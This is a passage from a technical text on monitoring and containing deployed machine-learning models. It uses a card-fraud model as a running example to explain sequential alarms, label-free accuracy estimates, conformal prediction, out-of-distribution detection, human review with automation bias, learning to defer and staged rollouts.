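The alarm comes after about 1,100 frauds. If the miss rate had risen to 50%, it would have come after about 200. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that bounds that adapt to how much the losses vary work better than this simple one, and bounds based on betting worked best in their simulations.

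The company sees 1,000 frauds a day, so it needs little more than one day's data to be sure that the model has become less accurate, but it has to wait 45 days for that day's disputes. Faster labels can therefore save a large company weeks, compared with hours for a better statistical test.

The rule is slow to detect a failure that follows a long period of good performance, because L is a bound on the average risk since monitoring began. Suppose the company has already checked 10,000 frauds at the normal 30% when the rate rises to 40%. It would have to check more than 16,000 further frauds before the overall average even reached 0.362. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard solution, which is to start a new test every day and raise an alarm as soon as any of the tests does.

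With a new test every day, the company can no longer limit the chance of ever having a false alarm, but it can limit how often false alarms happen. If each test has a false alarm probability of 0.001, false alarms will be at least 1,000 days apart on average, provided the limit of 0.362 is right. Each test then needs more evidence, about 2,400 frauds in the example instead of 1,100. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another method for detecting when a change occurs, which also detects larger increases in risk sooner.

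### Estimating accuracy without labels

Many models output confidence scores, and the simplest methods for estimating accuracy without labels rely on them. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes one called difference of confidence, which assumes that if average confidence falls by five percentage points, accuracy does too.

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which usually gives better estimates. Suppose the payments company's language model correctly sorts 90% of a labelled set of cardholders' messages. The company chooses a confidence threshold, say 0.72, so that the model's confidence falls below it on 10% of those messages, the same share the model got wrong. If the model's confidence falls below 0.72 on 16% of this month's messages, the estimated error rate is 16%. In tests on a range of image and text collections,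 the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

The method assumes that, after the shift, the number of examples below the same threshold still matches the number of errors. Garg and colleagues don't derive this assumption from more basic ones. It held up well in their experiments, but they point out that, by their own proof, it must fail for some shifts.

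The fraudsters' move to small purchases is one of those shifts. Frauds among payments under $20 rise from 100 a day to 400, but the model's scores for those payments still match the old rate, so summing the scores gives an estimate of 100 a day.

Many models can fit the same training data about equally well, so another approach is to check whether such models agree on new data. If they do, the training data probably determined their answers. If they start to disagree, at least one must be wrong, possibly the deployed one.

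*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a monitor called D3M. It uses a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs, from which a program can draw many slightly different sets of predictions. Before deployment, the program takes a random batch of held-back cases, draws many sets of predictions, and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's usual answers. It repeats this for many batches to establish the normal range. After deployment, it does the same with a batch of new cases and raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate is above that of, say, 90% of the original batches.

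D3M doesn't need the original training data after deployment, which matters to hospitals that can't keep patients' records on every machine. On tissue images from a hospital whose slides looked different, it detected the loss of accuracy 89% of the time with ten images and 99% with 50. It was much less reliable on heart disease records, where it detected the loss 38% of the time with ten patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50, and results varied widely from one run to the next. An older method, Detectron, did better on those records with 20 or 50 patients, but it needs the training data and retrains models during monitoring.

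The most useful test of D3M for an operator used hospital records. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days. Its performance barely declined over the following years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on older ones, performance fell, and both D3M and the other methods they tried detected the drop.

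Their proof covers an idealized version of D3M with two possible labels, not the program they tested. It also assumes that the correct label for a given input stays the same and that the inputs don't change too much. Because of the first assumption, the proof doesn't cover the change in fraud tactics. Models trained on last year's payments would all agree that a $15 purchase is honest, so they would all miss the same new frauds.

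Later work still needs assumptions of this kind. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) estimates the accuracy of image classifiers without labels, and it frames the problem as one of covariate shift.

### Combining a few labels with many predictions

A company that can afford a few labels can get more out of them with the help of a second model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to guess the correct labels for a large number of unlabelled cases, then use a small labelled sample to correct for the second model's mistakes. In its basic form, the estimate is

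risk = (guessed risk on unlabelled cases) + (true risk on labelled cases) – (guessed risk on labelled cases)

Suppose a company runs a chatbot and wants to know how often its answers are wrong. A second language model judges 15,000 answers and marks 12% as wrong. People check another 1,000 answers and find that 14% are wrong, but the second model marks only 10% of the same 1,000 as wrong. It therefore underestimates the error rate by four percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 12 + (14 – 10) = 16%.

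This estimate is right on average, however bad the second model is. A good second model makes it more precise, because the human labels only have to measure the gap between the people and the second model, not the whole error rate. If the two disagree about 5% of answers, that gap varies much less from one sample to another than the error rate does. The variance of the estimate is then about 0.055 ÷ n, where n is the number of human labels, compared with 0.134 ÷ n for the human labels alone. The company therefore needs fewer than half as many human labels for the same precision.

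A poor second model could add more noise than it removes. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply both of its terms in the formula by a weight, which they keep adjusting based on how well the second model's guesses have recently tracked the true losses. If the guesses are worthless, the weight goes to zero and the estimate uses human labels alone. They use Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule with the new estimate in place of the old one, and the guarantee against false alarms still holds.

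In the language model experiment, the deployed model was Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answered questions from existing tests of knowledge and reasoning. At each time step, the monitor received one question with its correct answer and 15 without. From step 200, the researchers introduced questions that the model couldn't answer, and its true risk passed the permitted level at step 280. Using only the questions with answers, the monitor raised the alarm at about step 530. The table shows the average alarm time with different second models.

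| Second model | Alarm at step | Steps after the limit was passed |
|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | about 530 | about 250 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 509 | 229 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 498 | 218 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 477 | 197 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 472 | 192 |
| GPT-4.1 | 450 | 170 |

The best second model cut the delay by about a third. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so today's models would probably shorten the delay further. In a separate experiment with increasingly noisy photographs, the risk passed the limit at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for labels alone, and a monitor that used no labels never raised one.

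These delays depend on a generous allowance for false alarms. Unless they state otherwise, Zhang and colleagues allow up to a 25% chance of ever having one, and a company that wanted to limit that chance to 5% would wait longer. The labelled cases must also come from the same population as the unlabelled ones. Early disputes don't qualify because they over-represent frauds that customers notice quickly.

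### Testing what a fault does to accuracy

An alarm about the data can come from a change in customers or a fault in the pipeline, and the two can look the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that an estimate of accuracy can be very inaccurate if it is based on the wrong cause. Its example is a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Subscribers who listen less are more likely to leave. But if the pipeline fails to match some subscribers to their listening records, it records zero activity for people who are listening as much as ever.

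The researchers simulated both causes and tried to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1. They made three estimates, assuming in turn that the subscribers had changed, that only the recording had changed, and that the score was the same as before. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

| What really happened | Assume no change | Assume subscribers changed | Assume recording changed |
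|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The right assumption gives a good estimate and the wrong one is worse than doing nothing. When both things happen, neither assumption works.

Leest and colleagues recreate the current conditions using old data whose labels are known. If the pipeline's logs show that matching now fails for 30% of subscribers, a program deletes the matched values from a random 30% of the old records. It then gives more weight to old records that resemble today's subscribers, comparing only inputs that the fault didn't affect. It runs the model on the altered records and compares the predictions with the known labels. To find out how much a repair would help, the program repeats the test without that fault.

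The payments company could use this on the cents error. It would take last quarter's payments from the supplier, multiply the amounts by 100, run the model on them and count the honest payments the model refused. This takes an afternoon, and the company wouldn't have to wait for disputes, which refused customers will never file.

In experiments with real datasets and simulated faults, the combined method usually gave the smallest errors. When values were missing from the subscriber data, for example, its estimates of accuracy were off by 3 percentage points on average, compared with 13 for assuming no change. But assuming no change gave slightly better estimates of the F1 score of a model predicting loan defaults when values were missing.

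In a simulated twelve-week case in which labels arrived after 37 days, the method also helped decide what to repair first. In week 6, a changed payment code was doing the most damage, while fixing another fault that affected a large share of records would have achieved little. However, the method failed to detect a sharp drop in performance in week 8. The share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled in a week for reasons the researchers couldn't establish, and none of the inputs the method used for weighting reflected this.

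That failure follows from the method's assumption that people with the same values for the unaffected inputs still behave as they used to. In the main experiments, the researchers also assume that engineers have already identified every fault. They found that when they left out more faults, the estimates became less accurate but were still useful. They haven't yet tried the method on real incidents, where finding the fault may be the harder part.

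### The case for formal tests, and what companies do

Labels are also late and expensive in hospitals. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. According to the paper, clinicians often check models by hand, at irregular intervals and by looking at averages, so patients may already have been harmed by the time anyone notices a decline.

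One proposal is for hospitals to first use two-sample tests to check whether the data have changed, and then test whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance fixed in advance. A separate test would check whether performance still meets a required minimum. These tests would give regulators stated error rates that others could reproduce, instead of one person's visual judgment of a chart.

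They also recommend testing whether the pattern of right and wrong predictions has changed across different kinds of patients, since an average can hide a decline in one group. The payments company needs this test to detect the new version that raises the miss rate for one group of merchants from 30% to 65%. The alarm rule above, with the same limit, would detect the rise after about 90 of the group's frauds, which is five days' worth, once their labels arrive. A company that monitors many groups has to allow for the extra false alarms.

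Dolin and colleagues argue persuasively that error rates should be stated, but the tests they list for providing them are less convincing. Most of these tests are designed for a single comparison, so a hospital that ran one every month would face a growing chance of at least one false alarm. They also criticize a rival approach, conformal prediction, for assuming that the order of the data doesn't matter, which is often untrue in hospitals. But their own tests make the stronger assumption that cases are independent and come from a single distribution.

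To reduce the number of labels needed, they suggest labelling the cases about which the model is least certain, because models tend to do worst there. This is sensible for finding ordinary errors, but it would direct the payments company's staff away from the small fraudulent purchases that the model confidently approves. Some labels should therefore come from cases chosen at random.

Murphy and Underwood cite a 2024 survey by the Institute for Ethical AI and Machine Learning in which half of the practitioners who responded did not monitor their model's performance in production. They write that leaving an ordinary application unmonitored would count as professional negligence. They think models go unmonitored mainly because monitoring them is difficult. An alert needs a measure of quality and a threshold that stays meaningful over time, and many models have neither. Companies can still set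 alerts on the machines that run the models, but those miss much of what matters.

The figure is second-hand and is weak evidence of how serious the neglect is, since a model that suggests playlists may not need much monitoring. But it is consistent with the earlier survey of 188 practitioners.

### What early labels are worth

If the fraud model starts to miss 40% of fraud instead of 30%, another 100 frauds get through each day. At $100 per fraud, each day of delay costs the company $10,000. If the company starts a new test every day, it needs about 2,400 labelled frauds to be sure that the miss rate has risen. If it relies on complete disputes for those labels, the first arrive after 45 days and the rest take another two or three days. By then the company has lost about $470,000.

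Having staff investigate random payments would be far too expensive. Only one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, so they would have to investigate 2.4 million payments to find 2,400 frauds. At $5 per investigation, that would cost $12 million.

A cheaper way is to ask the customers. The company could pick 100,000 payments a day at random, including refused ones, and message each cardholder to ask whether they made the payment. If everyone answers, this finds about 100 frauds a day, and the alarm comes after 24 days instead of 47. That saves about $230,000 per harmful shift, or $920,000 a year if four begin each year. The company would send 36.5 million messages a year, so they pay for themselves if each costs less than 2.5 cents, including the cost of annoying customers. Doubling the number of messages would bring the alarm forward by another 12 days, but the extra messages would be worth only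 about 1.3 cents each.

Early disputes cost nothing and could produce an alarm in about two weeks. They work well for detecting a sudden fault that doesn't affect how quickly people notice fraud. But people are slower to notice a strange $15 purchase than a $1,500 one. Suppose that after the fraudsters move to small purchases, customers dispute only 40% of the missed frauds within ten days instead of 60%. The company would know of 160 of the 400 missed frauds, and the ten-day miss rate would be 160 ÷ 760, or 21%, almost the same as the usual 20%.

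The messages would reveal this change because the company decides whom to ask. The replies have their own bias, since some customers never reply and a thief who has taken over an account can say the payment was genuine. The company would still need to compare the replies with the disputes once those arrive.

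## Letting the model abstain and limiting what it can do

A monitor needs evidence from hundreds of frauds before it raises an alarm, and by then those payments have gone through. Containment works on one payment at a time. The payments company can let the model decide only the cases it is likely to get right, set limits on it that hold even when it is wrong, and have people check the rest. In experiments, reviewers miss a large share of the mistakes, yet many companies count on them to make the system safe.

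### Choosing which payments to pass on

In selective prediction, a model abstains when its confidence is too low. If g(x) is the confidence for case x and τ is a threshold, the model decides the case when g(x) ≥ τ and passes it on otherwise. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = share of cases the model decides

selective risk = average loss on the cases it decides

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces the idea of letting a model abstain to work by Chow in 1957. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes Chow's rule as abstaining when a decision has a high expected cost.

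For the fraud model, suppose a missed fraud costs $100, a wrongly refused customer $10, and a thorough investigation, including a call to the cardholder, $5. If a payment's score p is its true probability of fraud, approving it costs $100p on average and refusing it costs $10(1 – p). Without reviewers, the company should refuse payments that score above about 0.09, where the two costs are equal. With reviewers who are always right, approving is cheapest below 0.05, refusing is cheapest above 0.50, and investigating is cheapest in between. Suppose 5,000 payments a day score in that middle range.

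| Score | Payments a day | Fraudulent | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.50 | 500 | 400 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.09 to 0.50 | 2,000 | 300 | Refuse | Person decides |
| 0.05 to 0.09 | 3,000 | 190 | Approve | Person decides |
| Below 0.05 | 994,500 | 110 | Approve | Approve |

Without review, the model makes 2,100 mistakes a day (300 missed frauds and 1,800 refused customers), an error rate of 0.21%. With review, coverage is 99.5% and the model makes 210 mistakes on the 995,000 payments it still decides, so selective risk is 0.021%. Sending one payment in 200 to review therefore removes 90% of the model's mistakes. If the company can review fewer payments than this, it should review those with scores closest to 0.09, where an investigation saves the most.

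All this depends on the scores ranking payments correctly. With a perfect ranking, the company could send reviewers exactly the 2,100 wrong decisions. Rabanser and Papernot call the distance from this ideal the selective classification gap. They show that rescaling confidence scores to match observed accuracy, the usual remedy for unreliable scores, can't close the gap if it leaves the order unchanged, because the model then abstains on the same cases. In their tests on images, averaging five separately trained networks helped most because it changes the order. Rescaling still matters for Chow's rule, which needs a score of 0.05 to mean a 5% chance of fraud.

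The gap also widened as the test images became less like the training images. The models became what Rabanser and Papernot call "over-confidently wrong", and abstaining no longer separated easy cases from hard ones. The 110 frauds that score below 0.05 never reach a reviewer. If fraudsters move another 300 frauds to small purchases that score just as low, reviewers won't see those either.

### Split conformal prediction

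A model that reports 0.9 confidence may not be right 90% of the time. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set includes the right answer. The split version works with any trained model and needs only some labelled cases that the model wasn't trained on.

Suppose the company's language model classifies cardholders' messages as fraud, faulty goods or forgotten subscription. The company has nine labelled messages and will accept an error rate α of 20%.

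1. For each labelled message, subtract the probability the model gave to the correct category from 1. The results, in order, are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.60 and 0.85.
2. Calculate (n + 1)(1 – α), rounding up if necessary. Here n is 9, so this is 10 × 0.8 = 8.
3. Take the eighth smallest result, 0.60, as the limit.
4. For a new message, include every category whose probability is at least 1 – 0.60 = 0.40.

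If the model gives a new message 0.90 for fraud, the set contains only fraud and the company can act on the message automatically. If it gives 0.52 for fraud and 0.43 for a forgotten subscription, the set contains both and a person reads the message. A person also reads any message for which no category reaches 0.40.

The guarantee is

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 – α

The guarantee requires the labelled messages and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten is equally probable. The new message's result is then equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth, so it has at least an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, which puts the correct category in the set. This probability is an average over new messages and over the random choice of calibration messages, so it may not hold for a particular message or kind of message.

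This limitation is serious for fraud because a program that labelled every payment honest would meet a 99% guarantee while missing every fraud. The company can calibrate separately on fraudulent and honest payments, which gives a guarantee for each, but it needs enough labelled frauds.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the cases the company automates. Suppose 1,000 messages produce 700 sets with one category and 300 with two, and 900 of the sets are correct. If all 300 two-category sets are correct, only 600 of the 700 single-category sets are, or 86%. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) addresses this by jointly calibrating which cases the model accepts and how large the sets are, to meet a risk limit on the accepted cases. Engineers also like to compare several thresholds before choosing one, but *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026)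 points out that earlier work on selective classification controlled risk only for a single target fixed in advance.

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. Suppose a new scam involving fake parcel fees accounts for 30% of messages, and the sets contain the correct category for only 30% of those. The sets then contain the correct category for 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65% of all messages. The output doesn't show the company this drop, because the limit of 0.60 still comes from the old messages.

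Each repair has its own requirements. For a covariate shift, the company can weight each calibration case by how much more common that kind of input has become. This works only if the company estimates the weights well and the calibration data includes every kind of input now arriving. The parcel scam may fail both conditions, and it may not be a covariate shift.

Another method adjusts the permitted error after every label:

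next α = current α + γ × (target α – error)

where error is 1 if the last set missed the correct label and 0 if it did not, and γ controls the speed. A run of misses lowers α and makes the sets larger. This needs no assumption about the kind of shift, but it guarantees only the long-run error rate and it needs prompt labels. With disputes, it would be correcting today's sets for mistakes made 45 days ago.

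### Confident and far from the training data

Low confidence tells the company that a case lies near the boundary between fraudulent and honest payments. It doesn't reveal whether the model has seen anything like the case before. Take a very simple model that scores a payment by its amount in dollars:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(6 – 0.004 × amount))

Suppose a model refuses payments with high scores, and no payment in its training data was above $2,000. It gives a $1,000 payment a score of 0.12. A $40 grocery bill that arrives in cents, as 4,000, gets 0.99995. The model is almost certain because 4,000 is far from the decision boundary, though it is also far from all the training data. A rule that makes the model abstain when its confidence is low would not apply here, so the model would refuse the payment automatically.

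Out-of-distribution detection instead measures how different an input is from the training data, so the company can ignore the model's answer when the difference is too large. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a driverless train, which could identify camera images that are too dark or blurred for its obstacle detector and rely on a backup.

Researchers usually test detectors by training a classifier on one collection of images and showing it images from another. One measure, FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar images a detector accepts when it is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes results for OpenMax, an older method, on a classifier trained on photographs from ten categories. OpenMax accepted 48% of photographs from a similar collection with different categories, and even 23% of images of handwritten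 digits, which look nothing like the training photographs.

Newer methods do better, but progress on similar-looking images is slow. *RankOOD* (2025) compares 34 methods. Its own method was the best yet at telling apart similar images on one standard dataset, but it improved AUROC by only 0.5% over the next best method.

The payments company couldn't use the standard setting, which rejects 5% of familiar payments, because it would send 50,000 payments a day to reviewers who can handle 5,000. A setting that rejected fewer would miss more of the unfamiliar payments. Where the company knows what is new, it may do better with a simple rule, such as sending the first few thousand Irish payments to a separate procedure. Neither approach would catch the small fraudulent purchases, which closely resemble honest ones in the training data.

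### Limits outside the model

A limit outside the model works even when nobody can tell that a prediction is wrong. *Planning for Mistakes* lists fixed output ranges, manual overrides for known problems and hand-written rules. The payments company might cap the number of cards the system can block in an hour, and prevent it from blocking any card based on a single score. The company can also make mistakes easier to undo. If a payment is legitimate, sending the cardholder a message to confirm it does much less harm than refusing it.

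The chapter also describes a doer-checker design, in which a second component monitors the model and can overrule it. The checker usually monitors the effects of the model's predictions, because a program that could judge the predictions directly would make the model unnecessary. For example, if a model controls a train's speed, the checker can apply the brakes when a separate sensor shows that the train is leaning dangerously in a curve.

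The checker could count the fraud model's refusals, which are normally 2.5 in 1,000 payments, and stop the model from handling a supplier's payments after 20 refusals in its last 1,000. When the supplier switches to cents and the model starts refusing one payment in ten, the checker would stop it after about 200 payments, or six minutes, without anyone needing to know the cause. The company would turn away about 20 honest customers instead of 5,000 a day.

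A simpler backup then has to take over, and it must not fail for the same reason. A rule that refuses any payment over $2,000 would refuse the same grocery bills. A second fraud model trained on the same data would probably refuse them too. The lecture slides for *Planning for Mistakes* warn that redundant software and models are rarely independent. The company's backup could use the card's history and a list of stolen cards, neither of which depends on the payment amount.

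The slides also recommend isolating critical components from less critical ones. In 1997, someone entered invalid data into a database on the US warship *Yorktown*. The resulting division by zero crashed the ship's whole network and left it without propulsion for three hours.

### Refusing or approving by default

If both the model and its backup fail, the company has to either approve or refuse every payment until one of them is working. In an average hour it handles about 41,700 payments, of which 42 are fraudulent. Approving them all costs about $4,200. Refusing them all turns away more than 41,600 honest customers and costs about $416,000. Fraud would have to rise from 0.1% of payments to 9% before refusing became cheaper.

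Figures from a real merchant support the same conclusion. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) worked with a large online retailer and its fraud analysts. They estimated that blocking a good payment costs 0.8 times its value, including the risk of losing the customer, and that approving a fraudulent one costs three times its value. At those costs, blocking every payment is cheaper than approving every payment only if fraud makes up more than 21% of payments by value (0.8 ÷ 3.8). Only 15% of the payments the retailer found suspicious enough to review were fraudulent. Approving all of those would still have been cheaper than blocking them all, unless the fraudulent payments were on average about one and a half times as large as the honest ones.

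These averages don't account for two problems. Thieves who notice that every payment is going through will make more and larger ones, so approving everything by default is safe only for a short time. The loss from a fraud also grows with the amount, so the company should approve small payments and ask the cardholder to confirm large ones. Other systems need a different default, such as keeping a train in the station when the system can't detect whether its doors are clear.

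The company should decide in advance how the system will respond to a failure, and test that response. At Cloudflare, two versions of the same proxy responded differently to the same bad file, and both responses harmed customers.

### How well reviewers catch mistakes

The retailer studied by Amarasinghe and colleagues is the closest real match to the payments company. Its model automatically approved 82.1% of transactions and declined 3.2%, and most of the rest went to analysts. Three professional analysts reviewed 500 past transactions from this middle group without the model's score and another 500 with it. They could approve a transaction, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

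| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| Honest transactions declined | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Average time | 79 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Revenue lost to mistakes | 9.5% | 8.9% |

With the score, the analysts worked faster and turned away fewer honest customers, but they still missed half of the fraud, and the reduction in lost revenue wasn't statistically significant. Adding explanations of the score slowed them down without improving their decisions, although they reported feeling more confident. There were only three analysts, and they all went through the stages in the same order, so practice may explain some of the differences. Several of the researchers worked for Feedzai, a fraud detection company.

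*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study with the same analysts, found that the score lowered their accuracy from 62% to 51%. Half of the transactions in its artificial sample were fraudulent, so 51% is about as good as random guessing. The later study used the real fraud rate and did not reproduce the drop.

If the payments company's reviewers did as well with the score as these analysts, they would catch 242 of the 490 frauds sent to them each day and refuse 541 honest customers. Reviewing 5,000 payments a day at 51 seconds each takes 71 hours, the work of about ten full-time analysts, and costs about $3,000 at $40 an hour.

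| | Frauds let through | Honest customers refused | Cost of review | Total cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 300 | 1,800 | $0 | $48,000 |
| Quick look | 358 | 641 | $3,000 | $45,000 |
| Thorough investigation, always right | 110 | 100 | $25,000 | $37,000 |

The quick review saves a little money because it turns away fewer honest customers, but it lets through more fraud than the model alone, so adding reviewers to stop fraud would be counterproductive. A thorough investigation costs eight times as much but is still better value if it is nearly always right.

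Most of these payments also can't wait for either kind of review. Someone ordering a sofa online won't notice an hour's delay, but a customer in a shop is waiting at the till. For payments in shops, the company would have to ask the cardholder to confirm the payment instead.

### Automation bias

The analysts missed frauds partly because they saw only the cases the model was unsure about, which were harder to judge. Reviewers also make mistakes because of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them.

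*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes the clearest measurement, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures show how strongly people can defer to AI suggestions, but they don't measure how often patients are harmed, because real products are unlikely to be wrong so often.

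*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found, in a smaller test, that experience fully protected readers from the AI's false alarms. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated scans as unremarkable 23% of the time, down from 63%, while very experienced readers' ratings didn't change. But the test had only nine readers and 20 scans.

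In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate after correct feedback and 4.8 points less accurate after incorrect feedback. By these figures, feedback improves accuracy overall if it is right more than about a quarter of the time. However, the reviewer's job is to catch the model's mistakes, and its advice makes the reviewer less accurate in those cases.

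The design of the task also affects how many errors people catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants marked fewer figures as wrong when they had to type in a correction for each one. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy didn't fall. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference. People who viewed AI favourably missed more errors than sceptics did. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions.

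The payments company should therefore make approving and refusing equally easy. If a refusal requires a written reason and an approval takes one click, reviewers will probably approve more fraud.

### When review helped

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) provides large-scale evidence that people and a model can do better together. It followed 461,818 women screened for breast cancer in Germany, 260,739 of whom had at least one radiologist using AI. The radiologist read each scan first. An alert prompting a second look appeared only if the radiologist called the scan normal and the AI rated it highly suspicious.

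After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and they didn't call back more women for further tests. They accepted fewer than half of the 2,233 alerts they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so this wasn't a randomized trial, and the unadjusted difference was smaller (6.4 against 6.0). The system also marked scans it considered normal before the radiologist opened them, so the first reading wasn't fully independent. Some of the researchers worked for the AI's maker.

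The timing of the AI's suggestion probably matters. Dratsch's radiologists saw it while they were still deciding, whereas the German radiologists saw it after they had reached their own judgment. An earlier simulation, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, went further and sent doubtful scans to radiologists without revealing the AI's classification.

The choice of reviewer also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. But the retailer's analysts were also experts doing their usual job, and they missed half of the fraud. Expertise may stop people from deferring to a machine without making them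 good at the task.

The company can measure its reviewers' accuracy by adding payments already known to be fraudulent or honest to their queue. It should keep the share of fraud in the queue close to the usual level, which is about 10%, a hundred times the rate among all payments. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that reviewers may change their standards without noticing when a queue has more positive cases than usual.

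The queue also needs a limit. A fault like the cents error could double its length overnight, and tired reviewers who click through warnings offer little protection. Payments that nobody reaches in time should go to the backup rule.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold doesn't account for who will review the case. If the reviewers are worse than the model at judging some kind of payment, passing those payments to them does harm even when the model is unsure. A method called learning to defer trains a program to estimate how likely the model and each reviewer are to be right, and to assign the case accordingly.

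Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, applied this to fraud detection. One model estimates the probability of fraud, and another estimates each analyst's chance of being right. A third program then assigns a whole batch of cases to minimize the expected cost within each analyst's workload limit, so that the best analyst doesn't get every case.

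A test of the method used applications to open bank accounts, with one model and nine analysts sharing the suspicious ones. In one typical scenario, the mistakes per 100 cases, weighted so that a missed fraud counts as 1, were as follows.

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Reject every suspicious application | 4.79 |
| Model decides alone | 4.58 |
| Assign cases at random | 4.0 |
| Earlier method of learning to defer | 3.63 |
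| New method | 3.4 |

The experiment shows that good assignment gets more out of useful reviewers. Random assignment also beat the model alone, but this isn't evidence that real reviewers help, because Alves and colleagues simulated the nine analysts and designed each one to do better on average than rejecting everything. The 50 analysts in the related public dataset, *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023), are also simulated.

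Another difficulty with real analysts is that the program can learn only from cases where someone knows whether the analyst was right. Refused payments produce no disputes, so an analyst who refused every payment would have no recorded mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) concludes that learning to defer can't deal with such missing labels. The random messages to cardholders would reveal some wrongful refusals. The company could also approve a few payments its reviewers wanted to refuse and see whether disputes follow.

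## Releasing a new model in stages

Human reviewers and fixed limits contain single bad decisions, but a new version of the model can get thousands of payments wrong at once. If the payments company retrains every month, it replaces a model whose weaknesses it knows twelve times a year, and tests before release find only some of the new model's weaknesses. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* cites an interview study by Shankar and others that takes its title from a practitioner's remark, "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production". In a staged rollout, the new version decides few or no payments at first, and the company gives it more only if the results are good.

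### Five ways to try out a new version

In a replay, also called a backtest, the company runs the new version on past payments and compares its decisions with the known labels. In a shadow test, both versions score live payments, but only the old version's decisions take effect. In a canary release, the new version decides a small share of live payments, such as 1%. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns customers to the old or the new version, often half to each, to measure which does better. In a gradual increase, the company raises the new version's share in steps, from the canary's small share to all payments.

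| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Mistakes on past payments, even in small groups of merchants | New kinds of payment, faults in the live software | Nobody |
| Shadow test | Faults with live data, slow responses, disagreements with the old version | How customers and fraudsters react to the new decisions | Nobody |
| Canary release | The effects of the new decisions | Rare failures and small differences | 1% of payments |
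| A/B test | Which version does better on a chosen measure | Anything the company doesn't measure | Up to half of customers |
| Gradual increase | Problems that are too rare for the canary or need heavy use | Harm that appears after the last step | More people at each step |

A shadow test has another advantage over a replay besides fresh data. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that copied live requests arrive in real batch sizes and lengths, which a fixed set of test cases doesn't reproduce.

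Replay is by far the best test for the new version that is worse for one group of merchants. The group has 20 frauds a day, so 45 days of old payments contain 900. The old version caught about 630 of them and the new one would catch about 315, a gap that would be obvious if the results were broken down by group. In a 1% canary, the group produces only one fraud every five days. Detecting even a gap this large reliably takes about 28 frauds per version, so the canary would have to run for about 140 days.

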